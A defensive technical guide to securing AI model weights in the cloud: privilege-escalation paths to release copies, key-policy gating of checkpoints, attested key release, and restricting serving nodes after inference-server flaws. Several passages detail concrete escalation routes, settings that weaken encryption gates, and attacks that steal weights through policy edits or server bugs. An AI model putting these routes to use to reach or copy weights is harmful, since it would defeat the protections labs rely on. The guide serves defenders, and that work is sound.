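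Finding all the edges is much harder than searching them. Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and extracted 219 patterns by which permissions can spread from one kind of identity to another. They sorted the patterns into five categories: asking AWS directly for more permissions, getting an intermediary service to grant them, inheriting them from a group or role, running code as another identity, and creating or resetting another identity's credentials. The second category contains 149 of the patterns, and PMapper, a well-known open-source tool, covers none of them.

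Hu and Khurshid also distinguish paths that are open now from paths that an identity could open. For instance, the right to edit a role's trust policy should count as an edge to that role, even if nobody can assume the role under the current policy.

Their running example comes from the 2019 breach at Capital One, a US bank, which exposed more than 100 million customer records. The attacker controlled a cloud machine whose role could take on a second role that could read the files. In their model of the attack, the first role has no storage rights of its own, so a list of roles that can read the files directly would have left out the first role.

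### A notebook account two steps from the release copy

Suppose that only the serving role can read the example lab's release copy. (The example leaves out administrators who can edit the bucket's policy.) The lab also has a release tester, a small program that loads each new release the way a serving machine would and checks that it answers. These are the edges:

| Identity | Can become | Why |
|---|---|---|
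| Each of 60 researchers | Notebook account | They can open a notebook and run code |
| Notebook account | Release tester | It can create pods in the "jobs" namespace, where someone also put the release tester |
| Notebook account | Scheduler | It can launch a virtual machine under any role whose name begins with "job-", and the scheduler's role is "job-scheduler" |
| Scheduler | Release tester | It can create pods in every namespace |
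| Release tester | Serving role | The serving role's trust policy admits it |

The notebook account has no storage rights, but code in a notebook can start a pod as the release tester and then take on the serving role. Both rights have a legitimate purpose, since researchers need to start experiments from notebooks and the tester needs to load releases.

The lab then makes two cuts. First it moves the release tester to a namespace of its own, where the notebook account can't create pods. Then it replaces the "job-" pattern with the name of one role, the evaluator's. The table shows the search before and after:

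| Round | Before | After the first cut | After both cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Serving role | Serving role | Serving role |
| 1 | Release tester | Release tester | Release tester |
| 2 | Notebook account, scheduler | Scheduler | Scheduler |
| 3 | 60 researchers | Notebook account | Nobody |
| 4 | Nobody | 60 researchers | |
| 5 | | Nobody | |
| Total with effective access | 64 | 64 | 3 |

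The first cut didn't reduce the number of identities with effective access. It closed the notebook account's two-step path, but the account still had a three-step path through the scheduler. The lab should therefore repeat the search after every cut.

Every path in the graph goes through the edge from the release tester to the serving role. Cutting that edge alone would have reduced the total from 64 to 1 but also broken the release test. The lab could get the same reduction and keep the test by running it on a serving machine that isn't yet taking users' requests, so that no other identity needs the serving role. It's worth looking for a shared edge like this before cutting several others.

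The lab has to run a separate search for each copy of the weights. A search that starts from the final checkpoint would still find the notebook account and all 60 researchers, because notebooks are allowed to start evaluation jobs and the evaluator can read a checkpoint. The lab can't stop notebooks from starting those jobs without halting the researchers' work, so it has to rely on a reviewed evaluation program to keep their scripts away from the weights.

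### Ways to cut an edge

On AWS, the most direct way to close these paths is to name the roles that an identity may pass. On its Security Blog, AWS recommends against allowing "any role" in most cases. Name patterns are safer, but they also cover roles created later, and the engineer who names a new role may not know that the pattern exists. A policy can also name the service that may receive the role. A sample policy on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, does both, allowing one role to be passed only to virtual machines. AWS warns that using role tags to control which roles can be passed doesn't work reliably.

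Before removing a right to pass a role, the lab should check whether anyone uses it. Passing a role creates no log entry of its own, so searching the activity log for the right by name finds nothing even if it is in use. The entry for creating a machine or function shows which role it received.

On Google Cloud, the equivalent is to grant the two service account roles on individual service accounts. A grant on the project covers every service account in it, including those created later.

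Separate accounts and projects close many of these paths at once. An AWS identity can pass a role only to a service in the same account. If the example lab moves the serving role to a separate account, nobody in the research account can pass it, whatever their policies allow. The remaining paths into that account go through trust policies, all of which the lab can read in an afternoon. The separation weakens if someone creates a role in the research account that can assume the serving role, because people there can pass the new role instead.

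An organization-wide denial protects against later mistakes. On AWS, the lab could use service control policies, which limit permissions across an organization's accounts, to stop everyone except its release pipeline from passing the serving role or editing that role's trust policy. An engineer who later lets a notebook pass any role would then not reopen the path. These policies don't apply to the organization's management account, so the lab should run no jobs there. On Google Cloud, an organization can forbid new service account keys, which stops anyone with the Editor role from creating permanent credentials this way.

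Azure's assignment restrictions limit the kinds of resource that can carry a managed identity, for example to virtual machines only. Microsoft marked the feature as a preview in July, according to *Configure assignment restriction for user-assigned managed identities (preview)* (2026) from Entra Diff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. Identities are unrestricted by default. The restrictions don't control who can assign an identity, so if an identity is limited to virtual machines, someone who can create one and assign the identity to it can still use the identity. The feature mostly helps prevent reuse on forgotten services.

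Removing access on Azure may also take a while to work, because Azure caches managed identities' tokens for about a day and nobody can force an early refresh. If the identity got its access through a group, removing it from the group can take hours to take effect. Microsoft recommends granting permissions directly to the identity if that delay is a problem.

In Kubernetes, the first step is to separate service accounts into namespaces, because the built-in permission system can't let someone create pods under one service account and forbid another in the same namespace. An admission rule can, because the cluster checks each new pod against the rule before accepting the pod. The example lab could reject any pod created from a notebook that specifies a service account other than the evaluator's. The security standards that ship with Kubernetes block pods that request dangerous powers over the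 node, which is also important, but they don't restrict which service account a pod uses.

Some permissions let their holders get around admission rules. The Kubernetes documentation warns that permission to read a node through the cluster's proxy lets someone run commands in every pod on that node, bypassing both admission control and audit logging. The graph therefore needs an edge from anyone with this permission to every service account on the node, even though the permission looks read-only. Anyone who controls the admission checks or can edit a namespace's labels may also be able to loosen the rules.

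### Escalation through managed AI services

Managed AI services often add edges that the customer never drew, because by default they may run the customer's code under a service agent.

Unit 42's *ModeLeak* described two such flaws in Google's Vertex AI in 2024. In the first, anyone with permission to create a custom training job could read all of the project's storage buckets and database tables, because the job ran under a service agent with those rights. In the second, a malicious model deployed in the project could copy the other deployed models, including the fine-tuned layers of language models, which Google's console doesn't let customers export. A lab could have lost its weights this way if a data scientist had deployed a malicious model from a public site to try it out.

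Google has fixed both of those flaws, but a lab that hasn't attached its own account to each training job should still assume that anyone who can create jobs can act as the default service agent.

*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), from the security company XM Cyber, reports paths that need even less access. In one, the platform's read-only Viewer role let someone open a command line with full administrator rights on the main machine of a cluster running Ray, software that spreads AI work across many machines. From there, they could get the service agent's token and use it to read and write storage. In another, an attacker with permission to update a deployed AI agent could add a tool containing their own code, which would then run with the service agent's rights.

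Google told the researchers that the services were "working as intended", though it passed their report to its product team. The researchers recommend granting the permissions involved only to people who need them. Google had restricted the Ray token to certain services, so it couldn't be used to create tokens for other service accounts, even though the agent's role included that right. The token gave access only to storage and a few other services.

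Google did more in response when Unit 42 took over the service agent behind a deployed AI agent. Unit 42's *Double Agents* reports that Google changed the deployment process and rewrote its documentation, and recommends that customers replace the default service agent with their own service account.

That replacement is worth making, but it can also add edges. If the custom account is in a different project from the training jobs, Google Cloud requires the customer to let the platform's service agent create tokens for it. To use the account for serving, the customer must make the agent an administrator of the account. The agent can then become the lab's serving account, so the lab should add that edge to the graph and check who can reach the agent. Keeping the account in the same project as the jobs at least makes the token right unnecessary.

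Amazon had a similar problem with a toolkit for deploying AI agents on its Bedrock AgentCore service. Unit 42 found that the toolkit's default roles gave each agent rights over all the others in the account. A compromised agent could read other agents' memories and download their container images. It could also run code in any of the account's code interpreters, which run under separate roles, so an agent with few permissions could use those of the most privileged interpreter.

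In response, AWS added a warning to the documentation that the default roles are for development and testing, and told Unit 42 that nobody should use them in production. Customers have to fix the problem themselves by writing a narrow role for each agent, and a team that chose the toolkit for its convenience may not get around to it.

Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Dialogflow Service Agent Token Leak and Abuse* (2025) describes another such takeover, in Google's chatbot service. Keeping checkpoints in their own project reduces a lab's exposure to all of these takeovers.

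### What graph tools miss

Several tools draw these graphs automatically, and a lab with hundreds of identities should use one. The open-source ones are incomplete. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) catalogued 65 ways to escalate privileges on AWS, up from 21 in a list that a researcher published in 2018. Of the 65, 27 went undetected by every open-source tool that Datadog evaluated. AWS keeps adding services, and each new one that can run code under a role is likely to add a path. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) found that 18.8% of 789 serverless applications held escalation rights they didn't need.

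Newer tools detect more of these paths. Hu and Khurshid report that theirs found every escalation that the leading tools missed, including some in real companies. They also built a version that starts from a partial description of the customer's accounts and requests only the further details it needs. This would suit a lab that doesn't want to give an outside company a full map of who can reach its weights. The finished graph would also show a thief how to reach them, so the lab should protect it about as carefully as the weights.

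Tools often used to miss resource-side policies, so they could start their search from an incomplete list of readers. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) announced a commercial tool that reads bucket policies, encryption key policies and organization-wide limits, and covers more than 150 types of relationship. It also follows roles from Kubernetes clusters into AWS, so it would find the notebook's path in the example.

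A tool that ignores policy conditions will report paths that a network restriction already blocks. One that treats every conditional right as safe will miss paths whose condition is easy to meet, such as a trust policy that accepts outside tokens from too many sources. Some requirements aren't in any policy. Datadog Security Labs gives the example of permission to change a function's code, which helps an attacker only if a function exists, runs under a useful role and gets called. Reporting many paths that don't work can be as harmful as missing some, because the team will stop reading the list.

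Tools that read only permissions miss secrets stored in files. If a researcher saves a key for the exporter in a shared notebook folder, everyone who can open the folder can act as the exporter. The lab can scan for such secrets and, for each one, add an edge from everyone who can read the file to the account behind the key, keeping the edge until someone revokes the key.

The lab's own software can also hide edges. If the scheduler lets users specify the account their job runs under, anyone who can submit a job can become any account the scheduler can use. This doesn't appear in any cloud policy because the rule is in the scheduler's code. Similarly, anyone who can edit a shared script that the exporter runs each night can become the exporter, but a tool will probably record only that they can write to a folder. An engineer who knows the pipeline has to add these edges by hand.

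New edges appear whenever someone creates a role, edits a trust policy or adds a namespace, so a yearly search isn't enough. The example lab could run the search every night and send an alert if the number of identities that can reach the release copy rises above three.

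## Using encryption keys as a second gate on checkpoints

A nightly search for access paths will miss some, and one wrong line in a bucket's policy can let in an unintended reader. Encryption can limit the damage if a reader also needs permission to use the checkpoint's key. Whether a reader needs that permission depends on the cloud and on a few settings that are easy to get wrong.

### Envelope encryption

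A key management service (KMS) holds encryption keys and uses them on request, normally without handing them out. Sending a 2 TB checkpoint through such a service would be slow, so storage systems use envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the data and another key encrypts the first. AWS describes what happens when a program such as the example lab's checkpoint writer saves a file to S3:

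1. S3 asks the KMS for a data key, which will encrypt only this file.
2. The KMS generates the data key and returns two copies, one readable and one encrypted under the lab's KMS key.
3. S3 encrypts the file with the readable copy, then removes that copy from memory as soon as possible.
4. S3 stores the encrypted copy of the data key with the file.

When someone reads the file, S3 sends the encrypted data key to the KMS in a decrypt request. The KMS returns the decrypted key, which S3 uses to decrypt the file.

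In the example lab, each of the 512 training nodes saves its own piece of a checkpoint, so a checkpoint has 512 data keys and the 30-day run has 184,320, all encrypted under one KMS key. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, notes that with a KMS, reading the weights requires authorization in the KMS's policy rather than knowledge of a key. A lab can narrow, log and withdraw that authorization.

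To make encryption a second gate on checkpoints in S3, the lab has to create its own KMS key, which AWS calls a customer managed key. S3 has encrypted all new files by default since January 2023, but it manages those keys itself and readers need no separate permission to use them, so a file can be encrypted at rest without a second gate. If the lab chooses KMS encryption without naming a key, S3 uses a key that AWS manages. That key works for anyone in the account who can read the file, and the lab can't edit its policy.

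### Whose permission each cloud checks

According to AWS's *Forward access sessions*, when S3 receives a request for an encrypted file, it passes the requester's identity to KMS. S3 checks whether that identity may read the file, and KMS checks whether it may use the key.

Google Cloud instead checks whether its own storage service has permission to use the key. Each project has a storage service agent that encrypts and decrypts objects. Google Cloud says readers "simply access the object as they normally would", and the agent decrypts it if the agent still has permission and the key is still enabled. Azure works similarly. According to Microsoft's *Customer-managed keys for Azure Storage encryption*, an administrator assigns a managed identity to the storage account, and Azure Storage uses that identity to unlock a root key for the whole account.

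| Setup | Whose right to the key the cloud checks | What a storage reader with no key rights gets |
|---|---|---|
| S3 with its default keys | Nobody's | The weights |
| S3 with a customer managed key | The reader's | A refusal |
| Google Cloud Storage with a customer-managed key | The storage service agent's | The weights |
| Azure Storage with a customer-managed key | The storage account's managed identity | The weights |
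| Any cloud, if the lab's own programs encrypt and decrypt | The program that decrypts | An encrypted file |

If an engineer accidentally opens a checkpoint bucket to the public, a customer-managed key on S3 blocks anonymous downloads, because requests for files encrypted with that key need valid credentials. On Google Cloud, the Cloud Storage service agent would decrypt the checkpoint for anyone who requested it. A customer-managed key wouldn't have helped with the storage link that Microsoft leaked either, since Azure would have decrypted the files for anyone with the link.

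On Google Cloud and Azure, the lab can disable the key in an emergency to block all access to the data, including by programs that are authorized to read it.

On those clouds, the lab has to encrypt checkpoints on the client side if it wants the KMS to check each reader's rights. The checkpoint writer gets a data key from the KMS, encrypts its piece before uploading it, and stores the encrypted data key alongside. An evaluator then has to make its own decrypt request, and the KMS checks the evaluator's rights. But every program that reads or writes checkpoints needs this code, and a bug in it could make a checkpoint unreadable.

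Google Cloud also lets customers send their own encryption key with each request. This works only for individual files and can't be set as a bucket's default, so a program that omits the key will save the file without that protection. The customer also has to store the key, which brings back the stored secrets that workload identity removed.

The lab can check its setup in a few minutes by creating a test account that can read one harmless file in the bucket but has no permission to use the key, then trying to download the file with that account. If the download works, the key isn't a second gate.

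### How AWS key policies combine with permission policies

Every AWS KMS key has a key policy. AWS states that nobody has any rights to a key by default, including the account's root user and the key's creator, and that permission policies can't allow access unless the key policy lets them.

The default key policy does let them. It contains a statement that allows every action on the key to a principal ending in "root". This looks like a grant to the root user alone, but it stands for the whole account and lets the account's permission policies decide who may use the key. The table shows the combinations for a role in the same account as the key:

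| Key policy | Role's permission policy | Can the role decrypt? |
|---|---|---|
| Names the role | Doesn't mention the key | Yes |
| Has only the account statement | Allows decryption | Yes |
| Has only the account statement | Doesn't mention the key | No |
| Has neither | Allows decryption | No |
| Names the role | Denies decryption | No |

With the default key policy, access to the key is barely independent of access to the bucket. An administrator who can write permission policies can grant access to both, and a role whose policy allows all KMS actions on all keys can already use this one.

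Without the account statement, only the key policy and grants (a separate kind of permission) can allow decryption. AWS's *Default key policy* warns that if the policy names only one user and somebody deletes that user, nobody can manage the key, and the customer has to ask AWS Support to regain access.

AWS also suggests a middle option, in which the account statement covers every action except decryption. This prevents a broad permission policy from allowing decryption by accident, but an administrator can still rewrite the key policy to allow it, because the statement covers that action.

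If the key and the role are in different accounts, both the key policy and the role's permission policy must allow the request. This is useful for a lab because the people who manage roles in the research account then have no control over the key.

### A key policy for run-042

In this policy, the example lab keeps its keys in a separate account, 210987654321, and its storage roles in the research account, 123456789012.

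```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "Administrators",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": {"AWS": [
        "arn:aws:iam::210987654321:role/key-admin",
        "arn:aws:iam::210987654321:role/key-recovery"
      ]},
      "Action": [
        "kms:DescribeKey",
        "kms:GetKeyPolicy",
        "kms:PutKeyPolicy",
        "kms:ListGrants",
        "kms:RevokeGrant",
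        "kms:EnableKey",
        "kms:DisableKey"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "Writer",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/checkpoint-writer"},
      "Action": ["kms:GenerateDataKey", "kms:Decrypt"],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {"StringLike": {
        "kms:EncryptionContext:aws:s3:arn": "arn:aws:s3:::lab-checkpoints/run-042/*"
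      }}
    },
    {
      "Sid": "Readers",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": {"AWS": [
        "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/restorer",
        "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/evaluator",
        "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/exporter"
      ]},
      "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {"StringLike": {
        "kms:EncryptionContext:aws:s3:arn": "arn:aws:s3:::lab-checkpoints/run-042/*"
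      }}
    }
  ]
}
```

In a key policy, the resource "*" means only the key the policy belongs to. The administrators can manage the key but can't decrypt with it, and the recovery role ensures that deleting one role doesn't lock the lab out. The policy has no account statement and leaves out the right to delete the key, because deleting it would make all 360 checkpoints permanently unreadable. Write-once storage wouldn't prevent that, since the files would still exist but nobody could decrypt them.

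The lab has to write this policy by hand because the AWS console has a single list of "key users" and lets everyone on it both encrypt and decrypt.

The conditions use the encryption context, a set of labels that the KMS ties to a data key when it creates the key. A later decrypt request must supply the same labels or it fails. S3 uses the file's full address as the label by default, so the conditions let the roles use this key only for files in run-042's folder. The context isn't secret and appears in the activity log, so it shouldn't contain confidential names.

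The key now stops an identity that has only storage rights, such as a backup role that someone gave read access to every bucket, from decrypting checkpoints. It doesn't stop someone who can assume the evaluator's role, because that role has both storage and key permissions.

### Grants for one evaluation at a time

The policy lets the evaluator decrypt every checkpoint in the run, although an evaluation needs only one. The lab could edit the key policy for each evaluation, but a grant can achieve the same result with less risk of a mistake. A grant gives one identity certain rights to one key until someone deletes the grant, and it can require a particular encryption context.

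Each checkpoint has 512 files with different addresses, so constraining grants by address would take 512 grants per checkpoint. AWS allows 50,000 grants on a key, which is enough for only 97 checkpoints. It is better to have the writer add a custom label, such as the checkpoint's number, to each file as it saves it, which S3 allows. One grant that requires that label then covers the whole checkpoint. The scheduler creates the grant before the evaluation and deletes it afterwards.

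For this to work, the lab has to remove the evaluator from the "Readers" statement, because grants can only add rights. It also depends on the writer setting the labels correctly.

AWS compares the right to create grants with the right to edit the key policy. An identity that gets the right to create grants from a policy can let anyone decrypt, including identities in other organizations, even if it can't decrypt anything itself. The scheduler would therefore become one of the most powerful identities in the example lab, and it belongs in the graph of paths to the weights. The lab can attach conditions that limit which identities the scheduler can name and which rights it can pass on. Grants don't appear in the key policy, so a reviewer has to list them separately.

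Deleting a grant usually takes effect within seconds, but it can take several minutes. Someone who is already copying the weights might finish in that time.

### Settings that weaken the gate

Large uploads weaken the separation between writers and readers. The "Writer" statement includes the right to decrypt because S3 must decrypt the parts of a large upload before assembling them, as AWS's *Why can't I upload a large file to Amazon S3* explains. The writer can therefore read all 360 checkpoints if someone loosens the bucket policy.

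The example lab can avoid giving the writer the right to decrypt. Each piece of a checkpoint is about 3.9 GB, and S3 accepts files of up to 5 GB in a single request, which doesn't need that right. The writer would have to resend the whole piece if the connection failed, but that is a minor drawback compared with letting it read checkpoints.

Bucket keys weaken the gate in a less obvious way. They are an S3 option that cuts the cost of KMS requests by up to 99%. Instead of asking the KMS about every file, S3 gets one temporary key for the bucket and reuses it for a limited time. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* lists the consequences:

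- S3 doesn't check later requests against the key policy while it reuses the temporary key.
- The encryption context contains the bucket's address instead of the file's, so conditions that name a folder stop working.
- The KMS log has fewer entries, and they name only the bucket.

If someone turned on bucket keys in the example lab, the policy above would block the next save, because the bucket's address doesn't match the run's folder. An engineer under pressure might then widen the condition to cover the whole bucket, which would let every role in the policy use the key for any run encrypted under it. The log would also contain less detail about who read what, since AWS now lets sessions of the same role share a temporary key if their session policies match.

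The example lab would gain very little from bucket keys. If the writer uploads each piece in 40 parts, the run makes about 7.7 million KMS requests, which would cost $23 at an assumed price of three cents per 10,000. Bucket keys are meant for buckets with millions of small files, and a checkpoint bucket should have them turned off.

Using a single key for all the lab's models has a similar effect to loosening a condition. An evaluator that can decrypt one model can decrypt the others too, unless every statement has a correct context condition. The lab also couldn't disable the key for one model without cutting off the rest, including the model that users depend on. One key per run costs little, assuming a price of a dollar per key per month. On Azure, the equivalent is a separate storage account for each model.

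The writer can also save under the wrong key. If a program refers to a key by its short name, AWS looks the name up in the program's own account, so a key with the same name there could encrypt the checkpoint instead. The lab should use the key's full address, make that key the bucket's default and have the bucket policy reject uploads that specify any other key. A typo in that policy would block every save, because AWS doesn't check that the key in the policy exists.

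### Administrators who can rewrite the policy

The AWS Security Blog argues for having one team manage access to storage and another manage access to keys, so that a configuration error by one team doesn't expose the data. This works better against errors than against an attacker who takes over a key administrator's account, because the example lab's key administrators can't decrypt but can edit the key policy to give themselves permission.

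Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack on a model stored in AWS. An attacker who has taken over the company's administrator account finds the encrypted weights in a bucket, looks up the key, uses "a simple policy edit" to give themselves the right to decrypt, and reads the weights. The separate key account in the example stops an administrator of the research account from doing this, but not someone who controls the whole organization.

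Changes to the key policy are rare, so the lab can make them difficult without much disruption. As with emergency launches, it could require a second person's approval before anyone can use the administrator role. It could also alert people outside the key team whenever the policy changes or an unexpected grant appears.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest that a lab run its own KMS outside the cloud, which removes the risk that someone edits the cloud's policy. But the lab has to build the service securely and protect its network connection, and a mistake in either could create a bigger risk than the one removed. A separate account with few administrators is probably better for most labs.

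Their advice to keep the KMS offline by default and connect it only when a program needs to decrypt the weights is easier to follow for a particularly risky model. In the example lab, the key has to stay enabled during the run because the writer needs it every two hours. After the run, the lab can disable the key and enable it only for scheduled evaluations and exports.

### Releasing keys only to attested machines

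The policies so far check which role is asking, so a thief with a copied credential can decrypt from anywhere that the network rules allow. A KMS can also check the machine. AWS (2025) made this possible in September 2025 for its ordinary virtual machines, including those with AI chips. The example lab could use it for its evaluators as follows:

1. The lab builds a machine image and records a hash of everything in it, including the evaluator program.
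2. An evaluation node starts from the image, and its security chip measures what it loads.
3. The evaluator fetches an encrypted file and asks the chip for an attestation document. This is a signed statement of the measurements, with a public key whose private half stays on the node.
4. The evaluator sends the document and the encrypted data key to the KMS.
5. The KMS compares the measurements with the values in the key policy. If they match, it encrypts the data key with the node's public key and returns it.
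6. The evaluator decrypts the data key with its private key and uses it to decrypt the file.

A thief who has only the evaluator's credentials fails at step 5. AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM* confirms that the KMS refuses a request without an attestation document when the policy requires one. A thief who intercepts the KMS's reply can't use it without the node's private key.

S3's own encryption doesn't work with this scheme because S3 makes the decrypt request and has no attestation document from the evaluator's node to send. The lab therefore has to encrypt its checkpoints on the client side. It also has to remove the default account statement from the key policy, or a role could get the right to decrypt from its permission policy without attestation.

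The measurements describe how the machine started, and according to AWS's *Attestable AMIs*, later changes don't show up until it restarts. An attacker who takes over a running evaluator can therefore still get data keys, so the image should have no remote login and run only the reviewed evaluator. Someone must add each new image's hash to the key policy, and should remove the old hash once the last node has moved to the new image. Otherwise, an attacker could use an old image with a known flaw to get data keys.

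Google Cloud's version, Confidential Space, uses the same exchange as workload identity. Google's attestation service verifies the machine and issues a token that describes the software on it, and the lab grants key access only to tokens with the right description. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* says that the person running the program can have full administrative rights over its project and still not see the data. The design doesn't protect against tampered libraries inside the program, and Google expects the data's owners to review the program before sharing anything with it.

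Azure requires an exportable key because the attested machine receives the key itself. The machine can then decrypt everything encrypted under that key without requesting it again, so using a separate key for each model matters even more on Azure.

These checks may leave out the accelerator, where the weights end up. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a sequence that covers both the processor and the accelerators. A verifier sends the machine a fresh random number, and the machine returns evidence about both, tied to that number so that nobody can replay old evidence. The key service releases the model's key into protected memory only after this exchange.

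For the two highest levels in RAND's benchmark, Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the key has to be created inside the protected environment and never leave it. They warn that this is hard to build, partly because some such environments have no permanent storage for a key. They also point out that a model usually exists unencrypted before the lab prepares it for protected serving, and that insecure backups can defeat the scheme. Until the lab deletes those copies, a thief can steal the weights without breaking into the attested machines.

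### What revoking a key can't undo

Disabling a key stops future decrypt requests but doesn't affect weights already decrypted, including the copies in the memory of serving machines. With S3's server-side encryption, every successful download is a decrypted copy, so a thief who has already downloaded a checkpoint can keep using it.

Client-side encryption gives a little more protection, because a thief who copied only the encrypted files can't read them once the lab disables the key. The data keys are the weak point, because the 512 keys for a checkpoint, at 32 bytes each, total 16 KB, which would fit in a few log lines and pass any limit on outgoing traffic. Someone who has them can decrypt the files whenever they manage to copy them, without using the KMS again.

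Disabling a key also affects programs that the lab wants to keep running. A serving machine that already has the weights in memory carries on, but a new or restarted one can't load the model. Microsoft says that on Azure, reads and writes fail for all users. The lab should find out before an incident how long its service would last with the key disabled. Disabling a key doesn't protect the files from deletion. On Google Cloud, an account with sufficient storage rights can still list and delete them.

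Rotating the key, which means replacing it with a new version, helps even less after a theft. Google Cloud encrypts new files with the new version but keeps the old versions working so that existing files stay readable. If the lab thinks a thief has its data keys, it has to re-encrypt the checkpoints under new data keys and delete the old files, including old versions and backups. This works only if the thief hasn't already copied the old files.

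## Narrowing what serving fleets can read and do

The serving fleet has to decrypt the weights to answer requests, so restricting encryption keys can't stop it from reading them. Each of the example lab's 300 serving nodes holds a usable copy of the finished model while it processes text, images and files from strangers. A flaw in the program that handles those requests can give an attacker access to a machine that holds the weights.

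*CloakLM* (2026) proposes scrambling the layout of weights in accelerator memory. It also notes that weights in training are short-lived and sit on tightly controlled machines, while developers copy a finished model to many accelerators for serving, often in someone else's data center, where it stays in memory for long periods.

A node that serves a model must have access to its weights, but the lab can limit what else the node can reach and how quickly data can leave it.

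### Flaws in inference servers

An inference server is the program that loads a model and answers requests with it. Several popular open-source ones have had serious flaws since late 2025.

LMDeploy, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, lets users send the web address of an image, which the server then fetches. Older versions didn't check where the address pointed, so a user could make the server fetch pages from its operator's internal network. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attack that hit the security company's decoy server 12 and a half hours after the flaw appeared in GitHub's main list of advisories. The attacker first tried to get the machine's role credentials from its metadata endpoint, then looked for databases and administrative pages.

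According to Sysdig, nodes like this typically have broad roles that can read model files and training data, and can often assume roles in other accounts. Without those rights, the node's credentials would be nearly useless to an attacker. Sysdig's top recommendation is an AWS setting that requires a session token to query the endpoint. An attacker couldn't get that token through this flaw.

*Critical vLLM Flaw Puts AI Systems at Risk of Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2025) describes a worse kind of flaw in vLLM, another inference server. Anyone with access to its interface could crash the server and potentially run their own code inside it. An attacker running code there would get the weights in memory whatever the node's permissions, but a narrow identity would still protect the lab's other models, its checkpoints and its training data.

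SGLang, a third server, had a flaw that let a remote attacker copy all the loaded weights if no API keys were configured. The weights came from the server's memory, so restricting access to storage buckets would not prevent this. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published this and five other SGLang flaws on July 30, 2026, before any patches were available. It advises blocking access to the server from untrusted networks and disabling unused endpoints.

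### A serving node's life, step by step

A node needs different rights at each stage, and most of them only briefly:

| Step | What the node does | Right it needs | When the lab can withdraw the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Boots from an approved image | Download that image | Once it is running |
| Attest | Proves what it is running and gets a short-lived identity | Request that identity | Once the model is in memory |
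| Fetch | Downloads the encrypted release copy | Read one version's files | After the download |
| Decrypt | Gets data keys from the KMS and decrypts the files | Decrypt with one model's key | After the last data key arrives |
| Load | Copies the weights into accelerator memory | None in the cloud | Not applicable |
| Serve | Answers requests | Send answers and logs | When it shuts down |

A node that spends six minutes downloading the example lab's release copy and then serves for a week uses its storage access for 0.06% of that time. The node can hold the right to fetch the files and the right to decrypt them at different times only if the lab encrypts them on the client side.

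After loading the weights, the node should delete the decrypted files and the data keys, because another of the SGLang flaws let attackers read files on the server's disk.

### Separating the loader from the server

If one program does all six steps, it may still hold its rights to the weights when a malicious request arrives. The lab can split the work between two programs:

1. A small, reviewed loader runs in its own pod on the node, under its own identity.
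2. The loader fetches the release files, decrypts them into a folder in the machine's memory, and checks them against a signed list of hashes.
3. The inference server starts under a service account that has no cloud role. It can read the folder but not change it, and copies the weights into the accelerators.
4. The loader deletes the folder and exits.

A server that crashes needs to load the weights again. It should be able to request a reload, but not choose which model it gets. Otherwise, an attacker who compromised the server could use the loader to fetch a different model.

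The split between loader and server is weaker while the loader is running, because an attacker who breaks out of the server's container could take the loader's credentials from memory. The credentials also stay valid for a while after the loader exits, since AWS's shortest session is 15 minutes.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a different design, in which a program outside the protected environment handles only encrypted weights and one inside decrypts them and runs the model. The inside program can load many different models, so it may rarely need to change, which makes careful review practical. But it also parses users' input, and the two companies warn that a parsing bug could expose everything in the environment. Where the environment allows it, a separate loader inside would hold the right to decrypt, so the code that handles input wouldn't have it.

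### One version, one model, one region

The loader needs to read only the files of the current release, such as those in lab-release/model-a/v7/. It doesn't need to list the bucket, because the signed list contains the file names, and it doesn't need training data or checkpoints.

Write access is the most dangerous extra right. A compromised node that could replace the release copy could pass a tampered model to the other 299 nodes as they restart. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes how a malicious model could run code on a vLLM server in one configuration. An attacker with write access could use that flaw to spread from one node to the whole fleet. vLLM's maintainers fixed it in version 0.22.0. The loader's hash check would also catch the tampered copy, as long as no serving node can sign a new list.

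Engineers may need to return to the previous version if a release goes badly, so the loader's policy can allow both versions for a week or so. The release pipeline should then remove the older version from the policy. Otherwise, the fleet slowly gains access to every model the lab has released.

A lab with several models also has to decide how many loader identities to create. Suppose the example lab later divides its 300 nodes equally among four models in three regions:

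| One identity for | Identities | Models that a stolen credential can read | Nodes that can't load if the lab disables it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole fleet | 1 | 4 | 300 |
| Each region | 3 | 4 | 100 |
| Each model | 4 | 1 | 75 |
| Each model in each region | 12 | 1 | 25 |

Dividing identities by model limits what a thief can take. Dividing them by region makes an incident easier to handle, though it doesn't limit the theft, since every region has the same weights. A lab may hesitate to disable an identity that all its users depend on, which gives the thief more time. Twelve identities are few enough to manage, so the last option is probably worth the trouble, but it only works if servers for different models run on different nodes.

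### Fetching through an internal distributor

The nodes don't need storage rights at all if a distributor in each region downloads the encrypted release copy from the bucket and passes it on. The loaders can use the decryption key but the distributor can't, so someone who takes over the distributor gets files they can't decrypt. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* suggests a similar approach, in which the developer ships the model as an encrypted container image that is useless until it reaches a machine that has passed attestation.

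The distributor should check each node's identity and give it only the model it serves. An attacker on a node could still request that model's files, but a stolen credential wouldn't be enough to download them from outside the lab's network. This arrangement depends on client-side encryption, since otherwise the distributor would need the key and would see the weights.

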